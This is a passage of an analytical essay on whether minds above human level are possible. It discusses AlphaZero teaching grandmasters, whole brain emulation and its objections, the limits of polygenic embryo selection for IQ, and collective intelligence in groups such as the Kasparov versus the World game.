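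Closure would make the production premise harder to check, but the premise could still be true. AlphaGo Zero's makers didn't need to understand good Go, because the rules determine who wins. If a machine produced an explanation of consciousness, its makers might not be able to tell whether the explanation was correct. They could test any predictions that followed from it, and might come to trust it without understanding it.

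### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Chess is a small test of whether people can learn from a far stronger player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, even though it learned by self-play and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts in the network that people might not have.

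They searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that set AlphaZero's preferred lines of play apart from weaker ones. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were not already typical of human games. For each of these they chose chess positions that illustrated it well, and used them as puzzles. Four grandmasters then took part in a study with three phases:

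1. The players tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles, without help.
2. They studied AlphaZero's own solutions to those puzzles.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in all. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. If the phases were equal in size, each had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement was one extra puzzle solved and the largest was about five. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from easier puzzles in the last phase.

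The results still fit Deutsch's view fairly well. The players saw only moves, with no explanation in words, and they seem to have learned something they could use in new positions. A chimpanzee could study a grandmaster's games for years and learn nothing about chess. So AlphaZero's lead over grandmasters, though large, doesn't look like the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

However, Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a weaker player could learn. If AlphaZero also relies on patterns that nobody could teach to a weaker player, their method would have filtered those out before the grandmasters saw any puzzles. The study is evidence that people can learn some of what a stronger mind knows, but it can't show how much they couldn't learn.

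## Emulating a human brain and running it faster

David Deutsch's argument assumes that a computer could do whatever a brain does. If that is right, people could make a machine as intelligent as a human by copying a human brain. This approach, called whole brain emulation, would mean scanning a brain in great detail and reproducing its workings in a computer. It would require knowing how neurons behave, but not a theory of intelligence.

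Chalmers turns this prospect into an argument that there will be AI:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Chalmers treats the brain as a machine, by which he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. An emulation simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks people will be able to build an emulation because a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate anything made of them. The emulation would count as AI almost by definition, since it would behave like a person.

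The argument reaches only the human level. To get a mind above ours, people would have to run the emulation faster or change it.

### Souls and the image of God

Some dualists deny that the brain is a machine. Descartes held that an immaterial mind acts on the brain. If he was right, a perfect copy of the brain's physical parts would lack something that affects behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but this objection to emulation requires a stronger dualism, in which something nonphysical changes what the brain does. He finds little evidence for that. He adds that engineers might be able to emulate or create the nonphysical processes too, though this isn't obvious, and he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. Strong dualism seems to predict that some neurons fire, or fail to fire, in violation of the laws of physics. Neuroscientists haven't found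 any that do, but they have observed only a tiny share of the neurons in any human brain.

In the magazine article *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?* (Anissimov and Mijic), Michael Anissimov discusses a religious objection he calls the Imago Dei objection. If God made humans in his own image, it seems doubtful that people could build something superior, and God could have made us superior to begin with. Anissimov answers that human intelligence plainly has many shortcomings, and that some people have more of them than others.

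This is a good answer to the few believers who think human intelligence is perfect. Many theologians take the image of God to mean moral responsibility or a relationship with God, and on either reading the doctrine doesn't limit how intelligent a machine could be.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a result in logic proves that people can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A computer can list all the theorems of such a system, one after another.

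Let *F* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, *G*, that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose *F* proves *G*. Then a proof exists, and *F* contains enough arithmetic to confirm that it exists. So *F* also proves the negation of *G*, which makes it inconsistent.
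2. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.
3. Now suppose a computer could prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its results would be the theorems of some system *F*.
4. The mathematician can follow the reasoning above and see that *G* is true, but *F* doesn't prove it.
5. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't, and the same reasoning works against any other computer.

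The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that *G* is true. The reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that as well, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. If *F* described everything a human brain can do in mathematics, it might be far too long for anyone to check. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so an accurate *F* might not be consistent. Penrose answers that he means an ideal mathematician who corrects all errors. But even a mathematician whose methods are perfectly reliable might not know exactly what those methods are, or be able to prove that they are reliable.

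Even if the argument is sound, Chalmers can reply as he did to Bringsjord that an AI needn't be a classical computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physical quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, and engineers could presumably use those processes too. This reply works less well against Lucas, who took Gödel's theorem to show that the mind isn't a machine of any kind.

People can copy software exactly and run it on faster hardware, but they might not be able to do either with a device that depends on delicate quantum states. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on such states, an artificial brain may be possible but not offer a quick route beyond the human level.

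### Rules, skills and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers could never reproduce human thought because people don't think by following explicit rules. An experienced driver, for example, responds to the road without consulting any principles. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be a mechanism, for instance a network of simple connected units. Dreyfus was right that human knowledge is hard to write down as rules. But ordinary computers can run networks that learn without such rules, as AlphaGo Zero did, and the rules in a brain emulation would describe voltages in neurons rather than how to drive.

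Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a different objection in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They accept that the brain is physical, but argue that nobody can model it mathematically well enough to run it on a computer. Engineers can write good equations for a satellite's orbit because the objects involved keep their properties and interact in a few known ways. A brain is a complex system, like the climate or an economy. Its parts change as they interact, energy constantly flows through it, and it behaves differently in different settings. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning can't solve the problem either, because the brain's behaviour doesn't settle into a fixed statistical pattern, so past data won't represent the future.

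These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone could predict exactly what a particular person will do next year, but an emulation doesn't have to do that. Weather models stop matching the actual weather within a few weeks, but the storms they simulate after that can still be realistic. An emulated brain would similarly diverge from the original, but it might think just as well.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better case about what is practical. A computer could in principle simulate every atom in a brain, but there are around 10²⁶ of them, so this doesn't help engineers much. Any emulation people can build will leave out almost all of this detail, and it will work only if the missing details don't matter. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats which details matter as an open question. Candidates include hormones, the cells that support neurons,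 and the many chemicals that change how neurons respond.

### Whether the copy would have a mind

John Searle argued that even a working emulation of a brain would not have a mind. In 1980 he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce correct answers in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

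In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one each time. It could pass for a person but would have no intelligence of its own. This is a problem for anyone who identifies intelligence with behaviour, as Chalmers does for the purposes of his argument, but less of a problem for emulation, because a table of replies works nothing like a brain.

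Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make something up. A true emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

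Chalmers thinks a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important internal aspects of a mind. Many specialists seem to agree. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and respondents rated brain simulations as the type most likely to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously.

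The possibility premise depends more on what an emulation could do. If an emulated mathematician proved a theorem, the proof would be valid even if Searle were right.

### From worms to humans

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that fits both. The table compares the progress that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in five species.

| Animal | Neurons | Share of the wiring that researchers have mapped | What models have reproduced |
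|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | about 300 | All of it, in several individuals | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Some eye movements and responses to a moving scene |
| Adult fruit fly | about 166,000, including the nerve cord | All of it | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the cortex |
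| Human | about 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Nothing comparable; large simulations have mainly tested hardware |

The fly's central nervous system is the largest anyone has mapped completely. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the male fly's map in September 2026. But such a map, or connectome, gives only part of what a model needs.

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simple model of the fly's brain in 2024. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains how it works in Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

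*w*ᵢⱼ = *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ

where *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if they inhibit firing. The constant *c* is the same for the whole brain, and Shiu and colleagues found it by trial and error. So a neuron with 20 exciting synapses onto its neighbour pushes it towards firing four times as hard as a neuron with five. Every neuron also has the same threshold and the same delay, which is certainly false of real flies. The model still predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding.

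That is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and it suggests that wiring explains much of what a fly's brain does. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring is highly standardised, while learning shapes a mammal's cortex much more. A method that works on flies might therefore fail on mice.

Some claims about flies go much further. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected a 125,000-neuron emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had published the code for the brain, which came from Shiu's earlier work, but not the link to the body, which was new. Shiu is one of Zanichelli's co-authors and, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, a senior scientist at Eon. After the release of the male fly's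 map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not really use the fly's own wiring to connect its senses to movement. In one game, the fly had been trained so heavily on a single song that it hardly used its eyes.

The worm gives less reason for optimism. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, but according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025), sceptics still complain that there is no convincing digital worm. The best recent attempt, BAAIWorm, models 136 of the roughly 300 neurons and reproduces one kind of movement. In another study, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals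 that act outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules of which the worm has more than 300 kinds.

They blame the slow progress mostly on a lack of data, which seems fair. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even the worm's. But up to half the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still show normal worm behaviour. This suggests that an emulation could get many details wrong and still work, though it doesn't show which ones.

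### What a human brain would require

A complete scan of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although compression might reduce this by a factor of up to 128. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects have brought the figure down to around $100. At that price, mapping the wiring of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. Better software has since cut the cost of correction considerably.

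Computing looks like a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. If human neurons needed the same, the brain's 86 billion would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory and between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The memory would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of the leading chips of 2025, and large AI data centres hold far more. Human neurons may need more, and moving data between so many chips would slow the emulation down, but the hardware is at least imaginable.

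The hardest part may be learning how each neuron behaves. Researchers can slice and scan a dead brain for as long as they like, but they can record activity only in a living one, and light doesn't pass far through brain tissue. Recordings in mice reach about a million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no realistic way to record a whole mammal's brain neuron by neuron. They hope researchers will learn from small animals how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can do yet.

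The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brain emulation will happen, probably in a few decades. This is a forecast by people who work in the field, and the evidence so far supports only a weaker claim, that crude models can reproduce some functions of small brains. Chalmers's claim that people will be able to emulate a human brain remains plausible, but a good digital emulation of a worm would make it much more so.

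### A year of thought in 32 seconds

If engineers ran a working emulation a million times as fast as a brain, it would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds.

This is Vinge's weak superhumanity, and he guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, three weeks would last more than 57,000 years for the mind. To show that strong superhumanity takes more than speed, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At the same speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still think only about what dogs think about. The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses the same idea in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

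Rationally Speaking (2009), a blog that criticised a talk by Chalmers, similarly argued that machines already far exceed people in computing power and speed without being intelligent. This is a good reason not to predict AI from chip speed, and Chalmers agrees that software is the main bottleneck. But it doesn't count against a fast emulation, which would already have the right software.

The dog is not a perfect comparison either, because an emulated physicist, unlike a dog, could write things down and build on earlier discoveries. Still, people thinking at normal speed could eventually reach the same results, and if McGinn and Chomsky are right that human minds cannot answer some questions, a faster human mind could not answer them either.

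A fast emulation would also have to wait for physical experiments. At a million times human speed, an experiment that takes a day would last about 2,700 years of the emulation's own time. Signal travel time would limit how fast the emulation itself could run. Signals between distant parts of a brain take several milliseconds, which would have to shrink to several nanoseconds. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so thousands of chips would have to fit into a space a few metres across. A thousandfold speed-up would be much easier, and the emulation would still do a year's work in less than nine hours.

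### Editing the copy

Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He thinks emulation could lead to AI+ only if people combined it with another method.

One such method is to change the copy. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes scanning people's brains, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing it. People editing the copy could add neurons to the cortex without being limited by the size of a skull, or try to increase the number of things the mind can consider at once. Vinge similarly allowed, in his example of a dog, that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might do something different at high speed.

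Nobody knows which changes to an emulation would help, but researchers could look for them by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero's makers didn't know which moves were best, either. Researchers would copy the emulation, alter the copy, test it, and keep the change if it helped. If each altered copy needed a year of experience before anyone could judge it, a machine running at a million times human speed could test about a million changes in a year, one after another. So running an emulation faster could help people search for a better kind of mind, though it wouldn't turn the emulation into one.

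The search could still fail. The parts of a brain depend on each other, so most changes would probably do harm. Removing BAAIWorm's synapses disrupted its crawling, but improving a brain is much harder than breaking it. Editors would also need a test of intelligence that the altered minds couldn't pass without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers also raises the possibility that human brains are at a local maximum, where every small change makes them worse and only a complete redesign would improve them.

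Differences between people are some evidence that the average brain is not at a local maximum. John von Neumann's brain followed the same general plan as everyone else's, so fairly small changes to an average brain can greatly improve its mathematical ability. But Chalmers's AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent human, and people editing a brain like von Neumann's would have no better brain to use as a guide.

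## Selecting human embryos for intelligence

Someone editing an emulated brain wouldn't know which changes help. Human reproduction is similar, because each child gets a new mixture of its parents' genetic variants (small differences in DNA between people), and some mixtures lead to more capable minds than others. If today's people are at a biological ceiling, no mixture of existing variants could produce a mind much better than the best so far. Otherwise, choosing among mixtures should lead further, even without a theory of how the brain works.

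### The best of ten

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics already test embryos for diseases that a single faulty gene causes. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out what parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence instead of a random one:

expected gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

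- ***E*(*n*)** is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations.
- ***s*** is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. For IQ in the whole population, it is 15 points.)

With ten embryos, *E* is 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom took *s* to be 7.5 points, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the calculation, compares this to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. With a hundred embryos, *E* is 2.51 and the gain is about 19 points. The other ninety embryos add only about seven points, because most of them fall short of the best of the first ten.

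The figure of 7.5 assumes an almost perfect predictor. As Turley (2021) points out, embryos from the same two parents vary less than embryos from different couples. If the parents are genetically no more alike than any two strangers, the variance of the predictions within a family is half the variance in the population. So if *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual IQ,

*s* = 15 × *r* / √2

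and *s* reaches 7.5 only if *r*² is ½. The predictor would have to account for half of all the variation in IQ, which is roughly everything that twin studies attribute to genes. Shulman and Bostrom were estimating what might eventually be possible, and nobody had a predictor anywhere near this good.

### What real predictors add

The real predictors are polygenic scores. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and find thousands of variants that are each associated with a very slightly higher or lower result. They calculate a person's polygenic score by adding up that person's variants, each weighted by the difference in results associated with it.

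Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated how much such a score would help. Their score accounted for 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired these men at random as if they were couples and simulated embryos for each pair. The best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average, and the best of five, a more typical number for one round of IVF, about 2.5 points. A thousand embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten.

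This is consistent with the figure of 11.5 points, because the gain rises with the square root of the share of variation that the predictor accounts for. A predictor that accounts for nearly twelve times as much variation as Karavani's should give about three and a half times the gain.

Chance can also make one family's gain very different from the average. Karavani and colleagues couldn't wait for embryos to grow up, so they looked at height in 28 large families whose children were already adults. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in five. Scores for height were much more accurate than scores for IQ.

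Karavani and colleagues mention another problem but didn't measure it for IQ. A score can predict well among strangers partly because it picks up advantages that whole families share, such as wealth. Those advantages don't help distinguish between embryos that would grow up in the same family. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, a recent study, compared non-identical twins in England and Wales. In early adulthood, the correlation between the score and general cognitive ability was 0.30 in the population but only 0.15 within pairs of twins. This score predicts better among strangers than Karavani's, but using it to choose among ten embryos would gain only about 2.4 points.

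The highest within-family figure comes from Tobias Wolfram and other scientists at Herasight, a company that sells genetic screening of embryos. They report a correlation of about 0.45 between siblings' genetic scores and their underlying ability, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). This figure includes a correction for the unreliability of short tests. Without the correction, it would be about 0.36 in the larger of their two samples. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, an earlier version of the work, describes that sample as 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

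The correction is reasonable, since parents would care about a child's ability rather than a short test result. But Herasight was testing its own product, and it hasn't disclosed exactly how it constructs the score, so nobody else can reproduce it. The company's scientists say their findings also hold for a score based on public data, which supports their general conclusions more than the figure of 0.45. They also found that Herasight's score worked nearly as well within families as between them, whereas the score in the university study lost half its strength within families.

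The formula gives these gains in IQ points for each correlation:

| Predictor | Correlation | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Herasight's score, within families, company's own test | 0.45 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Karavani and colleagues' score, in the population | 0.21 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| University twin study, within families | 0.15 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

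Critics and enthusiasts disagree about how far polygenic scores can improve. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that even the best possible score based on common variants, the usual kind, would gain about 6 IQ points from ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit at 9 points, assuming these variants account for a third of the variation in IQ.

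### Ten generations in a laboratory

Choosing once can only produce a person whom the same parents might have had anyway. To go further, Shulman and Bostrom proposed repeating the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. They call this iterated embryo selection:

1. Test a number of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
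3. Combine these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

If each of ten rounds of selection added 11.5 IQ points, the average would rise from 100 to 215. On a bell curve, about one person in 100 trillion would score that high, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, similarly describes a population whose average member is smarter than anyone in history.

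In practice, later rounds would add less as the useful variation ran out. Shulman and Bostrom note that avoiding the harms of inbreeding would require either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful recessive variants. The score would probably also become less accurate, because many of the variants in it are only markers that tend to sit near the ones that affect intelligence, and reproduction gradually separates them.

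With today's genetic scores, ten rounds of selection would add at most 73 IQ points on Herasight's figure and 24 on the university study's. The larger gain would raise an average IQ of 100 to 173, which is extremely rare, but some people score that high. The method would therefore surpass the most intelligent humans only with better genetic scores or many more rounds.

Nobody can do iterated embryo selection yet. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Biologists have made eggs from stem cells in mice, but Karavani and colleagues thought in 2019 that such methods were not close to being used in human reproduction.

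### Hsu's unused variants

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks the human genome allows far larger gains in intelligence than ten rounds of embryo selection would produce. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* points out that he has a commercial interest in the subject because he cofounded a company that screens embryos. In a 2014 magazine article, he argued that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants whose small effects simply add up, and that even the most gifted people have only slightly more of the favourable ones than everyone else.

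A simple model shows why. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each has a favourable and an unfavourable version, and a person is equally likely to have either. The number of favourable versions behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. It averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. If nothing else affects intelligence, 50 extra favourable versions add 15 IQ points, which is one standard deviation of IQ.

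The most intelligent person in a billion would be about six standard deviations above average and have about 5,300 of the 10,000 favourable versions. Someone with all of them would be 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu reaches the same figure and translates it into more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubts that IQ scores mean anything at that level.

The model's result depends heavily on how common the favourable versions are. If 99 per cent of people had the favourable version at each place, the average person would already have 9,900 of them, with a standard deviation of about 10. A person with no unfavourable versions would then be only ten standard deviations above average. This assumption may be closer to the truth for much of the genome, because evolution tends to keep harmful variants rare. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study that attributes more than half the variation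 in cognitive ability to rare variants that the usual scores miss. Still, ten standard deviations is 150 points, which would put a person well beyond anyone who has ever lived.

### Whether the effects keep adding up

Hsu's argument depends on small effects continuing to add up in people unlike any who exist. They seem to add up in the people researchers have tested. The university twin study found no sign that its scores worked differently at the extremes, and *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports a straight-line relationship as far as three standard deviations from the average score. But people at the top of that range were only about one to two standard deviations above average in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. That is far below the most intelligent person in a billion, let alone anyone more intelligent.

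Height shows how misleading it can be to extrapolate in a straight line. Like intelligence, height depends on a great many genetic variants with small effects. The standard deviation of men's height is about 6 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly 8 metres tall. His skeleton and heart would fail long before he reached that height, and something in the brain would presumably fail too before intelligence rose that far.

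But breeders have pushed animals' traits far outside their original range. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of 1950s birds of the same age. The effects must stop adding up somewhere, but it would be odd if they stopped exactly at the most intelligent person so far. On Hsu's model, that person happened to inherit the best combination of variants of anyone born so far, and somebody with a few dozen more favourable variants would be more intelligent still.

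### Variants that do harm

Karavani and colleagues point out that breeding animals for growth and production has also caused serious health problems. They warn that selecting for IQ would probably raise the risk of autism and anorexia, which have some genetic overlap with higher intelligence, although most psychiatric disorders are associated with lower IQ. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* gives some support to the warning about autism. Even within families, a higher genetic score for autism predicted slightly higher general cognitive ability at age 16. Herasight's scientists, by contrast, report no substantial harmful side effects from variants that raise cognitive ability.

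Both results concern small differences between ordinary people. A side effect too weak to matter in one choice among ten embryos could become serious after ten rounds of selection, and nobody would know until the children had grown up. This is a strong reason not to try repeated selection on people, but a weaker objection to the possibility premise. A mind more prone to illness could still be more capable than any before it, unless the side effects impaired its thinking.

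### What an IQ of 215 would measure

An IQ score shows where a person ranks within a population. Test makers give a large sample the same questions, rank the results and convert each rank into a score. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of people of the same age, but it doesn't measure how much better. Average performance has risen over the generations, so test makers have changed the conversion to reset the average to 100.

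An IQ score of 215 would mean ranking first among about 100 trillion people. No test maker could find that many people, or would know which questions to ask someone that able. IQ points also needn't represent equal amounts of ability, so the improvement from 200 to 215 might be much larger or smaller than the improvement from 100 to 115.

This objection defeats any claim about how far above us such a person would be, but someone who was better than us at some things and no worse at anything else would still be above us. Human variation is strong evidence that such a person is biologically possible. The evidence doesn't depend on anyone ever using embryo selection, because only a tiny share of the possible combinations of human genetic variants has ever occurred.

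Embryo selection is much weaker evidence for a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. Nobody can measure that gap in IQ points. More importantly, selection only rearranges variants that people already have, while much of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees consists of mutations that arose after the two lines split and that nearly all people now share. Ten rounds of selecting the cleverest chimpanzee embryos would presumably produce very clever chimpanzees, but they probably couldn't learn physics. Evolution crossed that gap through new mutations over millions of years. A polygenic score couldn't identify the mutations needed to cross another one, because researchers can only calculate it from differences between existing people.

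## Many minds working together

Brain emulation and embryo selection are both meant to improve a single mind. People more often get past the limits of one mind by working together, as they do in companies and laboratories. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would be a far more capable group of this kind. Whether it would be a mind above ours depends on what it could do that its best member couldn't.

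### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world's top chess player, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. His opponents, the "World Team", voted on each move and played the one with the most votes. Each side had about a day per move. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Microsoft, which hosted the game, recruited four teenage players to recommend moves to the team, apparently at Kasparov's suggestion.

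About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted at least once, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Many of the voters were weak players. In one round of voting, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves. A few years earlier, the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a similar team.

Kasparov narrowly won after 62 moves and four months. He said that he often couldn't tell who was winning, and that he had put more effort into this game than into any other. Computer analysis later showed that the team could still have drawn with a different 54th move.

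In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen credits the team's strength mostly to how it organised itself. One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, read the team's online forum and built a public "analysis tree", a branching record of possible moves and the best replies to them. The tree stopped people from repeating each other's work. Stronger players, including a Russian grandmaster, began to send her their ideas. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other advisers disagreed.

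A reader who commented on Nielsen's essay put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov. By the Elo formula, she should score only 9 to 15 points in a hundred ordinary games against him, so the team played far above her usual level. The same reader, a strong tournament player, doubted that the crowd contributed much to this. He could beat players 1,000 points below him without looking at the board, but they gave him real trouble when the pace was one move a day, because they could look up openings and try out moves on a board. He thought three ordinary grandmasters working together at that pace would be favourites against Kasparov.

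One game isn't enough to separate the effect of the crowd from that of the slow pace. Both sides also used chess programs, and Kasparov had human advisers and could read the team's forum.

### When a group beats its best member

Voting helps when people's mistakes cancel out. Suppose each voter has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two moves, independently of everyone else. A majority vote among three people will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority vote among 101 will almost always be wrong. With thirty moves to choose from, a crowd can choose well with fewer good judges, because the bad votes are split among many moves while most informed votes go to one or two.

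Mistakes cancel out only if they are independent. Once most voters followed Krush, her mistakes became the team's. She recommended the 54th move, which lost the game, although another adviser had suggested one that would have kept the draw.

A vote also can't choose a move that nobody has thought of. The team's most admired move, its tenth, was new to chess, and it won the vote because Krush found it and argued for it. A group can search more possibilities than one person, catch more errors and combine what its members know, but none of this requires a thought too complex for one person to have. If Towell is right that some patterns are visible only to a mind that can consider hundreds of variables at once, adding more people won't reveal them.

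However, this limit may come from the way people communicate. Billions of closely connected neurons can together understand chess, though no single neuron can. People exchange ideas through speech and writing, which are far slower than the signals inside a brain. Machines that exchanged their internal states directly might work together more like parts of one brain than like voters. Such a collective could have the advantages of a quality superintelligence, though nobody knows how closely connected its members would have to be.

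### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues asked whether the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five, and gave the groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance.

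This general ability was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (r = 0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (r = 0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns in conversation, and if they included more women.

Later results conflict. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor that depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, so their study was not an independent check.

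If the original finding holds, people can make a group more capable without making anyone in it more intelligent, which modestly supports the production premise. But Woolley and her colleagues compared groups with other groups, so the general factor doesn't show how far a good group can exceed its best member. An advantage over other groups at laboratory puzzles is also far smaller than the gap between species.

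### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

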